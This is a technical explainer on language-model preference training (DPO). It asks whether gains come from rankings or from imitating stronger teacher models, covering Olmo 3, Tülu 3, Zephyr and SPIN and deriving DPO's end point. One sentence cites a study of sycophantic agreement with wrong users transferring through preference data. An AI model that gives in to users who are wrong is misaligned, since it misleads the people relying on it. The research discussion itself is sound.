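# Separating preference learning from distillation in language model post-training

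## How preference training works and where a stronger model enters it

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one) and writes by picking one token after another. Developers first train it to predict a very large body of text, then put it through post-training, a series of shorter stages that teach it to answer questions and follow instructions. In one of these stages, preference training, developers take two responses to the same prompt, one marked as better, and adjust the model to make the better response more probable relative to the worse one. Human raters originally made the comparisons. In openly documented recipes, other language models now make many of them and often write the responses as well. These models are frequently more capable than the model being trained, which makes it hard to tell what the training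 has taught it.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open models, describes preference training on a model with 7 billion (7B) parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The model could already write out long chains of reasoning. For each prompt, the developers generated one response with Qwen3 32B, a much larger model, and one with Qwen3 0.6B, a much smaller one. They always marked the larger model's response as better. After training on these pairs, the 7B model's average over ten benchmarks rose from 70.3 to 72.9. On the same benchmarks, Qwen3 32B averages 83.2 and Qwen3 0.6B averages 35.1. The 7B model's score on the 2025 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 58.8 to 66.3, but its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 79.7 to 75.2. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) also describes training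 on this collection of pairs.

Here the 7B model is the student and Qwen3 32B is its teacher, meaning a model whose written responses serve as the student's training data. The student may have improved because it came to write more like its teacher, which is by far the better model. This is distillation, or improvement that comes from moving the student's output distribution (the probabilities it gives to all possible responses) towards another model's. The gain may instead come from the information that one response in each pair ranks above the other, which is preference learning. It could also come from neither. Perhaps the extra training changed the length or layout of the responses in a way that raises benchmark scores, and many other texts would have had the same effect.

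### From imitation to preference pairs

The simplest way to train on someone else's responses is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the student learns to reproduce given responses token by token. Its loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response to it, $\mathcal{D}$ the set of training examples and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over them. The student's parameters are $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability the student gives to the whole response, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The formula does not depend on how good $y$ is, so if a teacher wrote $y$, SFT only trains the student to imitate that teacher.

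A preference pair adds a second response. It consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. To turn such pairs into a training signal, most methods borrow the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 account of how people choose between two options. As Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, set it out, each response has a hidden goodness score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a rater prefers $y_c$ depends on the gap between the two rewards:

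$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the response with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Adding the same number to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so the comparisons don't measure how good either response is in absolute terms.

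The older procedure fits a separate network, the reward model, by making the observed choices as probable as possible under this formula. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the student to write responses that earn a high reward, minus a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. (The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution departs from another.) Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. Sharma and colleagues credit Rafailov and colleagues with showing in 2023 that the best student for a given reward has a closed form, so that the student's own probabilities can stand in for the reward. DPO tracks how far the log-probability of a response has moved since training began:

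$$g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The new symbol $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the student from before DPO began. ("Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model in training.) The DPO loss on one pair compares this change for the two responses, and training pushes down its average over all pairs:

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_c) - g(y_r)\,]\big)$$

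The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly such changes count.

At the start of training, neither log-probability has moved, so the expression inside $\sigma$ is 0 and the loss on every pair is 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, if training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 5, the expression becomes 1 and the loss drops to 0.31. The loss drops by the same amount if the chosen response's log-probability falls by 5 and the rejected one's falls by 15, even though the student has become less likely to write what its teacher wrote.

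The individual training steps are closer to imitation than this example suggests. Write $m$ for the expression inside $\sigma$. One step of gradient descent on a single pair moves the parameters in proportion to

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big]$$

where $\nabla_\theta$ denotes the change in parameters that raises a quantity fastest. The term in $y_c$ is exactly the update that SFT would make on the chosen response. The term in $y_r$ pushes down the rejected one, and the factor in front shrinks once the student separates the pair well. So DPO on teacher-written pairs always includes a dose of imitation, and the formula alone cannot show how much of the benefit comes from it.

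### Teacher, judge and evaluator

Sharma and colleagues distinguish three roles for a stronger model. A teacher writes responses for the student to train on, a judge (which they call a "critic") picks the better of two responses during training, and an evaluator scores the student afterwards. A teacher's response can give the student hundreds of tokens of facts, solution methods and phrasing, while a judge provides only one bit per pair. An evaluator gives the student nothing, but any bias it has directly affects the reported gain.

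The same model can serve as teacher, judge and evaluator. Sharma and colleagues deliberately used one model as both judge and evaluator, with the same instructions for each, and in some runs that model, OpenAI's GPT-4, was also the teacher. In other work the overlap came about through convenience, as two open recipes show.

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) became a standard collection of AI-judged responses. Its 63,967 prompts come from six public datasets. Each prompt was answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from Pythia-12B to GPT-4. The pool deliberately included different sizes of the same model family, so that a given writing style would appear in both good and bad responses. GPT-4 then read the four responses together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written rationale.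 Because GPT-4 was also in the pool, it sometimes graded its own responses, on about 4 prompts in 17 if the draw was uniform.

Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) used these scores to train Zephyr, a 7B chat model. They started from the base model Mistral 7B and fine-tuned it on about 200,000 dialogues that GPT-3.5 had generated. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they took the response with the highest mean score as chosen, picked one of the other three at random as rejected, and ran DPO. The paper calls GPT-4 the "teacher" because it supplied the scores, although in that role it acted as a judge. One pass of DPO raised the model's score from 6.64 to 7.00 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 10. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares the model's answers with those of an older model, the win rate moved from 85.65% to 86.07%, well within the reported error of about 1.2 points. GPT-4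 had written some of the chosen responses, scored the responses in every pair and graded the final model. Tunstall and colleagues list this as their main limitation and note that GPT-4 is known to favour models distilled from it.

A year later, the Allen Institute for AI built a larger version of the same pipeline for *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), assembling 271,409 preference pairs for its 8B student. For most of these, four models answered each prompt, drawn from a pool of GPT-4o and 21 open models of up to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o also rated every response on the four UltraFeedback qualities. The best-rated response became the chosen one, and a random lower-rated one became the rejected one. Another 19,890 pairs needed no ratings. For these, GPT-4o rewrote a prompt to drop one of its requirements, and the answer to the rewritten prompt became the rejected response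 to the original. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, note that this recipe relies on models stronger than the student for both writing and judging, and put the cost of GPT-4o's ratings at about $10,000.

The Tülu 3 student's average over twelve benchmarks rose from 60.6 to 64.7 after DPO. The largest gain, from 12.4 to 33.5, was on AlpacaEval 2, a later version of the benchmark used for Zephyr, and it accounts for over two fifths of the rise in the average. A language model judges AlpacaEval 2, but its preferences cannot explain the whole rise, because scores also rose from 31.5 to 42.0 on MATH and from 76.2 to 84.3 on GSM8K, two sets of mathematics problems with fixed answers.

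| Student | Who wrote the chosen responses | Who ranked the pairs | Who scored the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | Best-rated of four, from 17 models including GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, on both chat benchmarks |
| Tülu 3 8B | Mostly the best-rated of four, from a pool including GPT-4o | GPT-4o, for most pairs | Mostly answer checking; a language model on AlpacaEval 2 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | Qwen3 32B | Nobody: the larger model always wins | Answer checking, on the ten benchmarks above |

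In the Olmo 3 pairs, then, no judge evaluated individual responses. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, sort preference datasets by where the responses come from and how they are labeled, and they class this design as different sources with a fixed preference. The design makes the gain hard to explain because "chosen" always means "written by Qwen3 32B". The student can lower its loss by learning anything that distinguishes the two models' responses, whether that is sound reasoning or a habit of phrasing. In UltraFeedback-style pairs, the label depends less on which model wrote the response, since a strong model's response is rejected when the judge rates it below another.

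### On-policy and off-policy responses

On-policy responses are sampled from the current student, and off-policy responses come from any other source. If both responses in a pair are sampled from the student, the pair contains no text from a stronger source, so any outside information must enter through the ranking. With off-policy pairs, outside information can also enter through the text.

Preference data described as on-policy may be only partly so. Lambert and colleagues describe their preference data as on-policy, but in their breakdown of the final mix they label only 19,444 of the 271,409 pairs (about 7%) that way. Even in those pairs, the student wrote one response and another model wrote the other. Sharma and colleagues likewise paired a student response with a teacher response. Both designs leave the teacher's text in the training data. All responses in the Olmo 3 pairs are off-policy.

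### Why a before-and-after score cannot settle it

The difference between the student's scores before and after DPO combines the effects of several changes. During DPO, the student trains on text from stronger models, a ranking of that text, and some prompts it has not seen before. Its parameters also receive several thousand more updates.

The training settings alone can determine whether that difference is a gain or a loss. Lambert and colleagues ran DPO several times on the same UltraFeedback responses and rankings, each time starting from an early version of their student that averaged 55.7. They used a variant that divides each log-probability change by the length of the response. With $\beta = 5$, one pass over the data gave 57.3, and three passes at the same learning rate gave 53.4. With $\beta = 2$, three passes gave 46.8. Settings also mattered for Instella-MoE, a mixture of experts,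 which is a network that routes each token to a few of its many sub-networks. Its first DPO run, on the Olmo 3 pairs, left it less accurate than before. Its developers attributed the drop to a mechanism that spreads tokens evenly over the sub-networks. The top sub-network changed for 54% of tokens during DPO with the mechanism on and for 5% with it off. After they switched it off, DPO improved the quality of responses and preserved reasoning.

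For Zephyr, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, the score before DPO already reflects imitation of stronger models during SFT. GPT-3.5 generated the dialogues for Zephyr's SFT stage. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated part of the SFT data for Tülu 3, and the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 generated much of it for Olmo 3. A small further gain from DPO might therefore mean that the student had little left to learn by imitation, or that the ranking added little.

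The explanations make different predictions when an experimenter changes one ingredient and holds the rest fixed. If the gain comes from distillation, SFT on the chosen responses alone should produce much of it, and a teacher no better than the student should produce little. If the gain comes from preference learning, it should vanish when the labels are random. A gain that persists with random labels, or that only one evaluator can detect, is evidence for neither. More than one explanation can hold at once, and this is probably common.

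Whether a gain comes from preference learning or distillation matters most to whoever is training the most capable model in existence. A developer of small models may not care, as long as a stronger model is available to distill from. The developer of the most capable model has no stronger model to use, so methods that work by distillation stop working. A method that works through rankings might still work, provided someone can tell the better response from the worse. Geng and colleagues give some reason for hope, since they matched Tülu 3's results with chosen responses from a 3B model, but interpreting such a result requires controlled experiments.

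## What training on teacher-written pairs converges to

To interpret a controlled experiment, we need to know what each explanation predicts. We can derive the exact end point of DPO for an idealised student with unlimited data, unlimited training and enough capacity to represent any distribution of responses. Real training falls well short of this ideal, but the derivation still shows that very different kinds of training can lead to the same score, and it suggests measurements that would tell them apart.

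### Deriving the end point

Suppose that one source writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, as in the Olmo 3 pairs. Let $C(y)$ be the probability that the first source answers a given prompt with the response $y$, and $R(y)$ the same probability for the second source. Now take two particular responses, $a$ and $b$. The data contain $a$ as chosen and $b$ as rejected with probability $C(a)R(b)$, and the reverse with probability $C(b)R(a)$. Whenever these two responses meet, the odds that $a$ is the chosen one are therefore

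$$\frac{C(a)\,R(b)}{C(b)\,R(a)} = \frac{C(a)/R(a)}{C(b)/R(b)}$$

Nobody has judged whether $a$ is better than $b$. It wins more often whenever its ratio $C/R$ is higher.

DPO amounts to logistic regression on these outcomes. Its loss treats $\beta[g(a)-g(b)]$ as the log-odds that $a$ beats $b$, where $g$ is, as before, the change in a response's log-probability since training began. With unlimited data, a logistic loss reaches its minimum when the predicted log-odds equal the true ones, a textbook result that Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, restate for DPO. At the end point, then,

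$$\beta\,[\,g(a)-g(b)\,] = \log\frac{C(a)}{R(a)} - \log\frac{C(b)}{R(b)}$$

This has to hold for every pair of responses, which is only possible if $\beta g(y)$ equals $\log\,(C(y)/R(y))$ plus a constant. Writing out $g$ and taking exponentials gives the trained student:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{C(y\mid x)}{R(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $\propto$ means that the right-hand side is rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. *Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents* (Choi, Moon and colleagues, 2026) proves the key step, that the best score for a response is $\log(C/R)$ up to a constant, for any finite set of responses that both sources can produce. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the same expression for pairs from two fixed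 models and tests it on one trait, the tendency to give in to a user who is wrong.

If a judge instead ranks pairs of the student's own responses, both responses come from the same source, and authorship no longer predicts the label. The odds now depend on the judge. For a judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model with reward $r$, the log-odds are $r(x,a)-r(x,b)$, and the same steps lead to

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

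*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) gives a single formula that covers both end points. Training multiplies the student's starting odds of one response over another by $o^{1/\beta}$, where $o$ is the odds that the first beats the second in the data. When the pairs come from two fixed sources, $\log(C/R)$ takes the place of the reward, so training has the same effect as using a judge who rewards every response for being typical of the chosen source and untypical of the rejected one.

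### The same score by different routes

Suppose every response is either good or bad, and the student writes good ones half the time. Its starting odds of writing a good response are 1 to 1, so its final odds equal the factor by which training multiplies them.

If a strong teacher writes the chosen responses and the student writes the rejected ones, $C$ is the teacher's distribution and $R$ is the student's starting distribution. When 80% of the teacher's responses and 50% of the student's are good, the ratio $C/R$ is $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$ for a good response and $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$ for a bad one. With $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the student's even odds of writing a good response by $1.6/0.4 = 4$, so 80% of its responses end up good. The student matches the teacher exactly because $R$ cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the formula and leaves $C$, which makes this pure distillation.

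Halving $\beta$ to 0.5 squares the factor. With the same data, the odds become 16 to 1 and the student writes good responses 94% of the time, well above its teacher's rate. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds would pass a million to one. The pairs show the direction from student to teacher, and a smaller $\beta$ moves the student further in that direction.

Now give the same student much worse material. The chosen responses come from a model that is good only 30% of the time, and the rejected ones from a model that is good 15% of the time. The ratio is $0.3/0.15 = 2$ for good responses and $0.7/0.85 \approx 0.82$ for bad ones, a factor of about 2.4. With $\beta = 1$ the student rises from 50% to 71%, although both of the models that wrote its training data are worse than it was at the start. SFT on the same chosen responses would drag it down to 30%. (Delta learning, the method of Geng and colleagues,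 exploits this.)

In the final case, the student writes both responses, and when one is good and the other bad, a judge picks the good one 80% of the time. The good response's odds of winning are 4 to 1, and with $\beta = 1$ the student again ends at 80%.

A student can also match a strong teacher without training on any of the teacher's responses, by learning to prefer its own responses to those of a poor model. *Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) considers the case where the chosen responses come from the reference policy, and works out which rejected responses would lead DPO to a given target $\pi^*$. The ideal rejected distribution is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi^*)^{\beta}$. If the target writes good responses 80% of the time and $\beta = 1$, the rejected responses should come from a source that writes good ones 20% of the time.

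| Chosen responses | Rejected responses | $\beta$ | Odds multiply by | Good responses after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong teacher, 80% good | Student, 50% good | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| Strong teacher, 80% good | Student, 50% good | 0.5 | 16 | 94% |
| Weak model, 30% good | Weaker model, 15% good | 1 | 2.4 | 71% |
| Student, 50% good | Weak model, 20% good | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| Student's own, picked by a judge who is right 80% of the time | Student's own | 1 | 4 | 80% |

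An evaluator can't tell from a score of 80% whether the student copied a strong teacher, followed a judge or learned to avoid a weak model's habits. Comparing that score with the teacher's doesn't settle the question, because a student can match its teacher without distillation and can outperform it even with distillation.

### Responses the student almost never writes

The routes give different results once responses differ in more than one way. In an example with a third type, excellent, the student writes 0.1% excellent, 49.9% good and 50% bad responses, while the strong teacher writes 40% excellent, 40% good and 20% bad. When the rejected responses are the student's own and $\beta = 1$, the student again becomes a copy of the teacher, so 40% of its responses are excellent.

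Suppose the judge prefers excellent to good 80% of the time and good to bad 80% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it then prefers excellent to bad 94% of the time. Training on its rankings multiplies the weight of good responses by 4 and of excellent ones by 16, relative to bad ones. The student's responses are then 20% bad, 79% good and 0.6% excellent. Both students would still score 80% on a benchmark that gives full marks for anything good or better. On a benchmark that only excellent responses can pass, the student with the teacher would score 40% and the student with the judge would score 0.6%.

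Training with a judge can exceed this limit if the student writes fresh pairs after each round and each round starts from the latest student. Excellent responses then reach 34% after four rounds. But a judge can pick an excellent response only if the student writes one, and only about two in every thousand of the student's first pairs would contain one. A teacher puts such responses into the data from the start. The best place to look for distillation is therefore in things the student hardly ever did before training, such as stating facts it didn't know or using a method it had never tried.

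### What the rejected responses add

The weak-model example works because a pair contains information that the chosen response alone does not. Choi and colleagues demonstrate this with two responses, $a_1$ and $a_2$, that the chosen source writes equally often. SFT on the chosen responses takes any student to an even split. If the rejected source writes $a_1$ three quarters of the time, the ratio $C/R$ is three times higher for $a_2$, and with $\beta = 1$ a student that started at an even split ends up writing $a_2$ 75% of the time. If the rejected source instead writes $a_2$ three quarters of the time, the same student ends up writing $a_1$ 75% of the time. The chosen responses are the same in both cases, so imitating them cannot produce this difference.

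One method trains small agents that work inside a harness, the software that tracks an agent's situation and lists its available actions. A teacher chooses one action with the harness's information and another without it. The student imitates the teacher's full response and also learns to prefer the informed action to the uninformed one. On ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks, ordinary distillation gave success rates of 43.1% without the harness and 43.5% with it, while the full method reached 57.4%. The method also filters out invalid actions, so the preference training may not account for all of the gain. However, a version that kept the filter but replaced the preference training with more imitation of the informed actions did worse than the full method, which is good evidence that the rejected actions contributed to the gain.

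Teacher-written pairs do not necessarily provide a measure of quality. Choi and colleagues point out that the optimal score reflects which input the teacher had, not how useful the action was.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Dr. SoW*, tested how well $\log(C/R)$ for two models agrees with quality. They took 221 pairs of models, each pair from within the Llama or the Mistral family, and used the log-ratio of the stronger model's probability to the weaker one's as a reward to pick the better response in RewardBench, a set of human-verified comparisons. Accuracy was near 50%, the level of guessing, when the two models were about equally good, and rose with the gap between them. They recommend taking both models from one family, so that fewer unrelated differences affect the ratio. The Olmo 3 pairs use two models from the Qwen3 family with a large gap between them, so their ratio probably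 carries a good deal of information about quality.

### Pairwise training as open imitation

*On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) derives the DPO loss as a way to estimate the ratio of the chosen distribution to the reference policy, and concludes that DPO essentially imitates the chosen responses. The derivation assumes that the rejected responses come from the reference policy, and the paper's main result on reinforcement learning sets $\beta$ to 1. Under those assumptions, the conclusion is correct and describes the first row of the table. It does not apply to the weak-model pairs, where the student improves by moving away from the chosen distribution.

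Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) satisfies the first assumption by design. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. The student answers prompts from an existing SFT dataset. The dataset's response is the chosen one in each pair, and the student's is the rejected one. After training with a loss of the same form as DPO's, the new student becomes the reference policy and generates the rejected responses for the next round. Chen, Deng and colleagues derive the formula above for this case, writing $\lambda$ for $\beta$. They also prove that training stops changing the student only when its distribution matches the dataset's, and they acknowledge that this limits how good the student can become.

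To see the ceiling in the two-type example, suppose the dataset is 80% good and each round runs to its end point. With $\beta = 2$, the student's share of good responses rises from 50% to 67%, 74% and 77% over three rounds, approaching 80%. With $\beta = 0.5$, it jumps to 94% in the first round and falls back to 50% in the second, because after the first round the student is better than the dataset and the pairs train it to prefer the worse source. A student can stay ahead of its teacher only if it stops producing new rejected responses to pair with the teacher's text.

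Chen and colleagues started from the SFT version of Zephyr and took 50,000 prompts from the dialogues already used for its SFT. Over four rounds, the student's average on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points and the second 1.32, and later gains shrank towards zero, as expected when a student approaches a fixed target. The student was about level with the Zephyr model trained by DPO on GPT-4's rankings after the first round, and ahead of it after the second. Chen and colleagues describe the dataset as human-annotated and stress that their method, SPIN, needs no feedback from a stronger model. But GPT-3.5 wrote the dialogues, so by the definitions used here SPIN is distillation from GPT-3.5.

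This result complicates the most obvious control, fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone. Two more passes of SFT on the full set of dialogues gained less than 1%, so pairwise imitation improved the model far more than token-by-token imitation of the same text. Xiao and colleagues argue that the two would reach the same optimum with full coverage and unlimited computation, but that in practice SFT spreads probability over everything in the data, while the objective behind DPO concentrates it on the most likely responses. Even if this explanation is wrong, a DPO gain that SFT on the chosen responses fails to reproduce could still be a form of imitation.

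### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula holds when its assumptions are met. Won and colleagues tested it on a small synthetic problem in which each response is one of a fixed number of classes. They sampled the chosen responses from the reference policy and the rejected ones from the distribution their theory prescribes, then trained a student with DPO. This student converged closer to the intended target than students trained with four other losses. Language models violate the assumptions in several ways.

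Real responses are long, so $C/R$ takes extreme values. If every token of a 500-token response is just 10% more probable under the chosen source than under the rejected one, the ratio for the whole response is $1.1^{500}$, or about $5\times10^{20}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula raises that to the tenth power, and no student gets anywhere near such an end point. Two different models will hardly ever write the same long response, and *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) notes that estimators that learn a ratio by contrasting samples can be unstable when the two distributions barely overlap.

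Finite data make this worse. Most pairs are labelled only once, so in the dataset the chosen response always beats the rejected one. The observed odds are therefore infinite, and the student can always lower the loss by widening the gap between the two responses. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), summarising earlier work by Fisch and colleagues in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, report that the rewards implied by the student's probabilities grow without bound and that even preferred responses can end up with a probability near zero. This overfitting may be why Lambert and colleagues got worse scores from three passes over their pairs than from one.

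Training has no finite end point, so the outcome depends on when it stops. A single small step goes in the right direction. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that such a step raises a response's probability if the response wins more often than the student's current probabilities imply. Stopping early therefore acts much like raising $\beta$. In the two-type example, a run with the strong teacher and $\beta = 0.5$ passes through 80% on its way to 94%. If training stops at 80%, the student matches its teacher, but only because of when it stopped.

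The result also depends on which responses the pairs cover. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) observes that DPO contains no explicit gradient that would raise the probability of a high-quality response missing from the pairs. Any such increase has to come from generalisation, which the formula doesn't describe.

The reward formula also needs preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry model. Under that model, a judge that picks $a$ over $b$ 80% of the time and $b$ over $c$ 80% of the time must pick $a$ over $c$ 94% of the time. Otherwise, as Wills and colleagues show, no reward can reproduce its choices, and a larger model won't help. Pairs from two fixed sources always meet this condition, since $\log(C/R)$ is itself a score. The result also depends on where the student starts, because DPO only multiplies the odds the student already has. If 5% of the student's responses are good at the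 start, a judge that prefers good responses to bad ones 80% of the time raises that share to just 17%. Yang and colleagues treat such cases as a point where DPO and reinforcement learning differ. That seems too strong for the idealised setting, where both have the same optimum and leave the student at 17%.

### When the chosen responses become less likely

DPO on teacher-written pairs often makes the teacher's responses less probable, whereas plain distillation should make them more probable. The DPO loss allows this. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls even as the loss falls. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also reports large drops on a held-out test set, for both chosen and rejected responses.

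The formula predicts some displacement. In the exact-distillation example, the average log-probability of a chosen response (counting only its type) rises from −0.69 to −0.50. With the weak-model pairs it falls from −0.69 to −0.97, because 70% of the chosen responses are bad and the student is learning to write fewer bad responses. It also falls with the strong teacher if $\beta$ is 0.1, because the student then stops writing the bad responses that make up a fifth of the teacher's output. A fall in the chosen responses' probability is therefore evidence against exact copying, but the student may still be improving, and may still be learning from its teacher.

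In other cases, the change in probabilities has nothing to do with quality. Razin and colleagues trained three small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to prefer one word over another as the response to a single prompt. The probability of the preferred word fell by 0.21 to 0.96 at its lowest point. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, and some of the words that gained probability were harmless variants such as lowercase "yes". When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most.

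The formula doesn't determine where that probability goes. Neither source writes "Yes" in the second example, so $C/R$ for "Yes" is zero divided by zero, and the pairs don't constrain its probability. The result depends instead on the network's internal geometry. Training pushes the student along the difference between its internal representations of the two words. If those are similar, as for "No" and "Never", what they share cancels out, and the remaining direction may favour a word with the opposite meaning. Won and colleagues instead attribute displacement to broad goals, such as following instructions well, that require the student to spread its probability over more responses. That may fit ordinary chat data, but it's hard to see how it would apply to a single prompt with one-word answers.

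Displacement can also undo the behaviour the pairs were meant to teach. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with refusals of unsafe requests as the preferred responses. Its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a set of such requests, fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two responses had the most similar internal representations prevented the drop, and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss. Although the loss went down as intended, the student moved neither towards the preferred responses nor in the direction of the ranking.

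## Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone

The simplest test of the distillation explanation is to leave out the rejected responses. In this test, called the imitation baseline, an experimenter takes the student as it was before preference training and runs SFT instead of DPO, using the same prompts and chosen responses.

The argument for fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone assumes that SFT gives the student all of the teacher's text and none of the ranking, that the student gains everything it could from copying that text, and that no other difference between the SFT and DPO runs affects the score. If these assumptions hold, the score after SFT shows what imitation contributes, and anything DPO adds comes from the contrast with the rejected responses.

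The assumptions often fail. In UltraFeedback-style data, the chosen response is the one a judge rated best of four, so SFT on it already uses the judge's ranking. The Olmo 3 pairs avoid this problem because the chosen response always comes from the larger model. SFT can also be a poor way to copy the chosen responses, as the SPIN experiments showed. And researchers have less reason to tune a baseline than the method they are proposing.

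SFT and DPO can favor different students even when trained on the same pairs. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) gives an example with three possible responses and one training pair, in which the first response is preferred to the second. The SFT loss reaches its minimum only when the student always writes the first response. The DPO loss reaches its minimum there too, but also when the student writes the first response 20% of the time and the third 80% of the time, even though the third never appears in the data. So if SFT and DPO lead to the same score, imitation is enough to produce a gain of that size, but the DPO student may have improved in a different way.

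### GPT-4 as teacher or as judge

In early 2024, Sharma and colleagues asked whether developers got more out of a strong model by having it write responses or compare them. They took about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations with responses written by GPT-3.5. They then had GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude answer the same prompts. The students were pretrained models from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families.

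Some students went through SFT on a teacher's responses to all the prompts, and others went through SFT on 10% of the prompts and then DPO on the remaining 90%. The SFT share was small because SFT beyond the first 10% of the data had barely improved Llama 7B. For each DPO prompt, a judge (GPT-4 or Claude) picked the better of the teacher's and the student's responses. The same judge then scored the finished student on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval.

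With GPT-3.5 as the teacher and a stronger model as the judge, DPO raised the win rate by more than 10 points over SFT on GPT-3.5's responses. The one exception was Llama 7B with GPT-4 as judge, which gained much less. SFT on the teacher's responses is already an imitation baseline. The SFT and DPO students had both trained on GPT-3.5's text, so copying GPT-3.5 can't explain the difference.

Next, Sharma and colleagues used the same model as teacher and judge. SFT on GPT-4's responses matched or beat training on GPT-3.5's responses and GPT-4's rankings for every base model, and the results with Claude were similar. When GPT-4 was both teacher and judge, DPO added little or nothing to SFT on GPT-4's responses. With Claude in both roles, the Llama 7B student trained with DPO did worse than the one trained with SFT alone. Sharma and colleagues concluded that AI feedback helps when the judge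 is better than the teacher, and that the gains reported for open models had largely made up for weak SFT data.

This was sound practical advice, but the two results measure different things. Replacing GPT-3.5's text with GPT-4's changes the text the student trains on. The success of that swap shows that GPT-4's responses help a student at least as much as its choices between other responses do. It doesn't show that the earlier 10-point gain came from imitation. The run with GPT-4 in both roles is the better imitation baseline because the text is the same with and without DPO, and in that run the contrast added almost nothing.

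However, the design gave the rankings little chance to affect the results, and no run shows what the students could have learned from rankings alone. Every pair contained a teacher response because this produced better students than pairing two of the student's own responses. GPT-4 presumably preferred its own response to the much weaker student's nearly every time, so the labels would have revealed little beyond which model wrote each response.

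Using the preference judge as the evaluator should have favoured DPO, which trains a student towards exactly the preferences that AlpacaEval measures. Sharma and colleagues point this out, and it makes SFT's strong results more impressive. But GPT-4 is also known to favour models distilled from it, which helps the SFT students. Because these biases work in opposite directions, the win rates don't show which student was better by any other standard.

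### Two attempts to explain the result

Llama 7B's small gain from DPO could have meant that its responses made uninformative pairs, or that the model had little capacity to improve. Sharma and colleagues tested this by swapping the preference data of Llama 7B and Mistral 7B, both of which had first gone through SFT on GPT-3.5's responses. Llama 7B won 45.0% of comparisons after training on its own pairs and 47.6% after training on Mistral's. Mistral 7B won 71.1% with its own pairs and 68.5% with Llama's. Swapping the pairs changed each model's score by 2.6 points, with reported errors of 1.6 to 1.8 points on each score, while Mistral 7B scored more than 20 points higher than Llama 7B with either set. The gain from DPO depends heavily on the student model, so a comparison of SFT and DPO on one model may not carry over to another.

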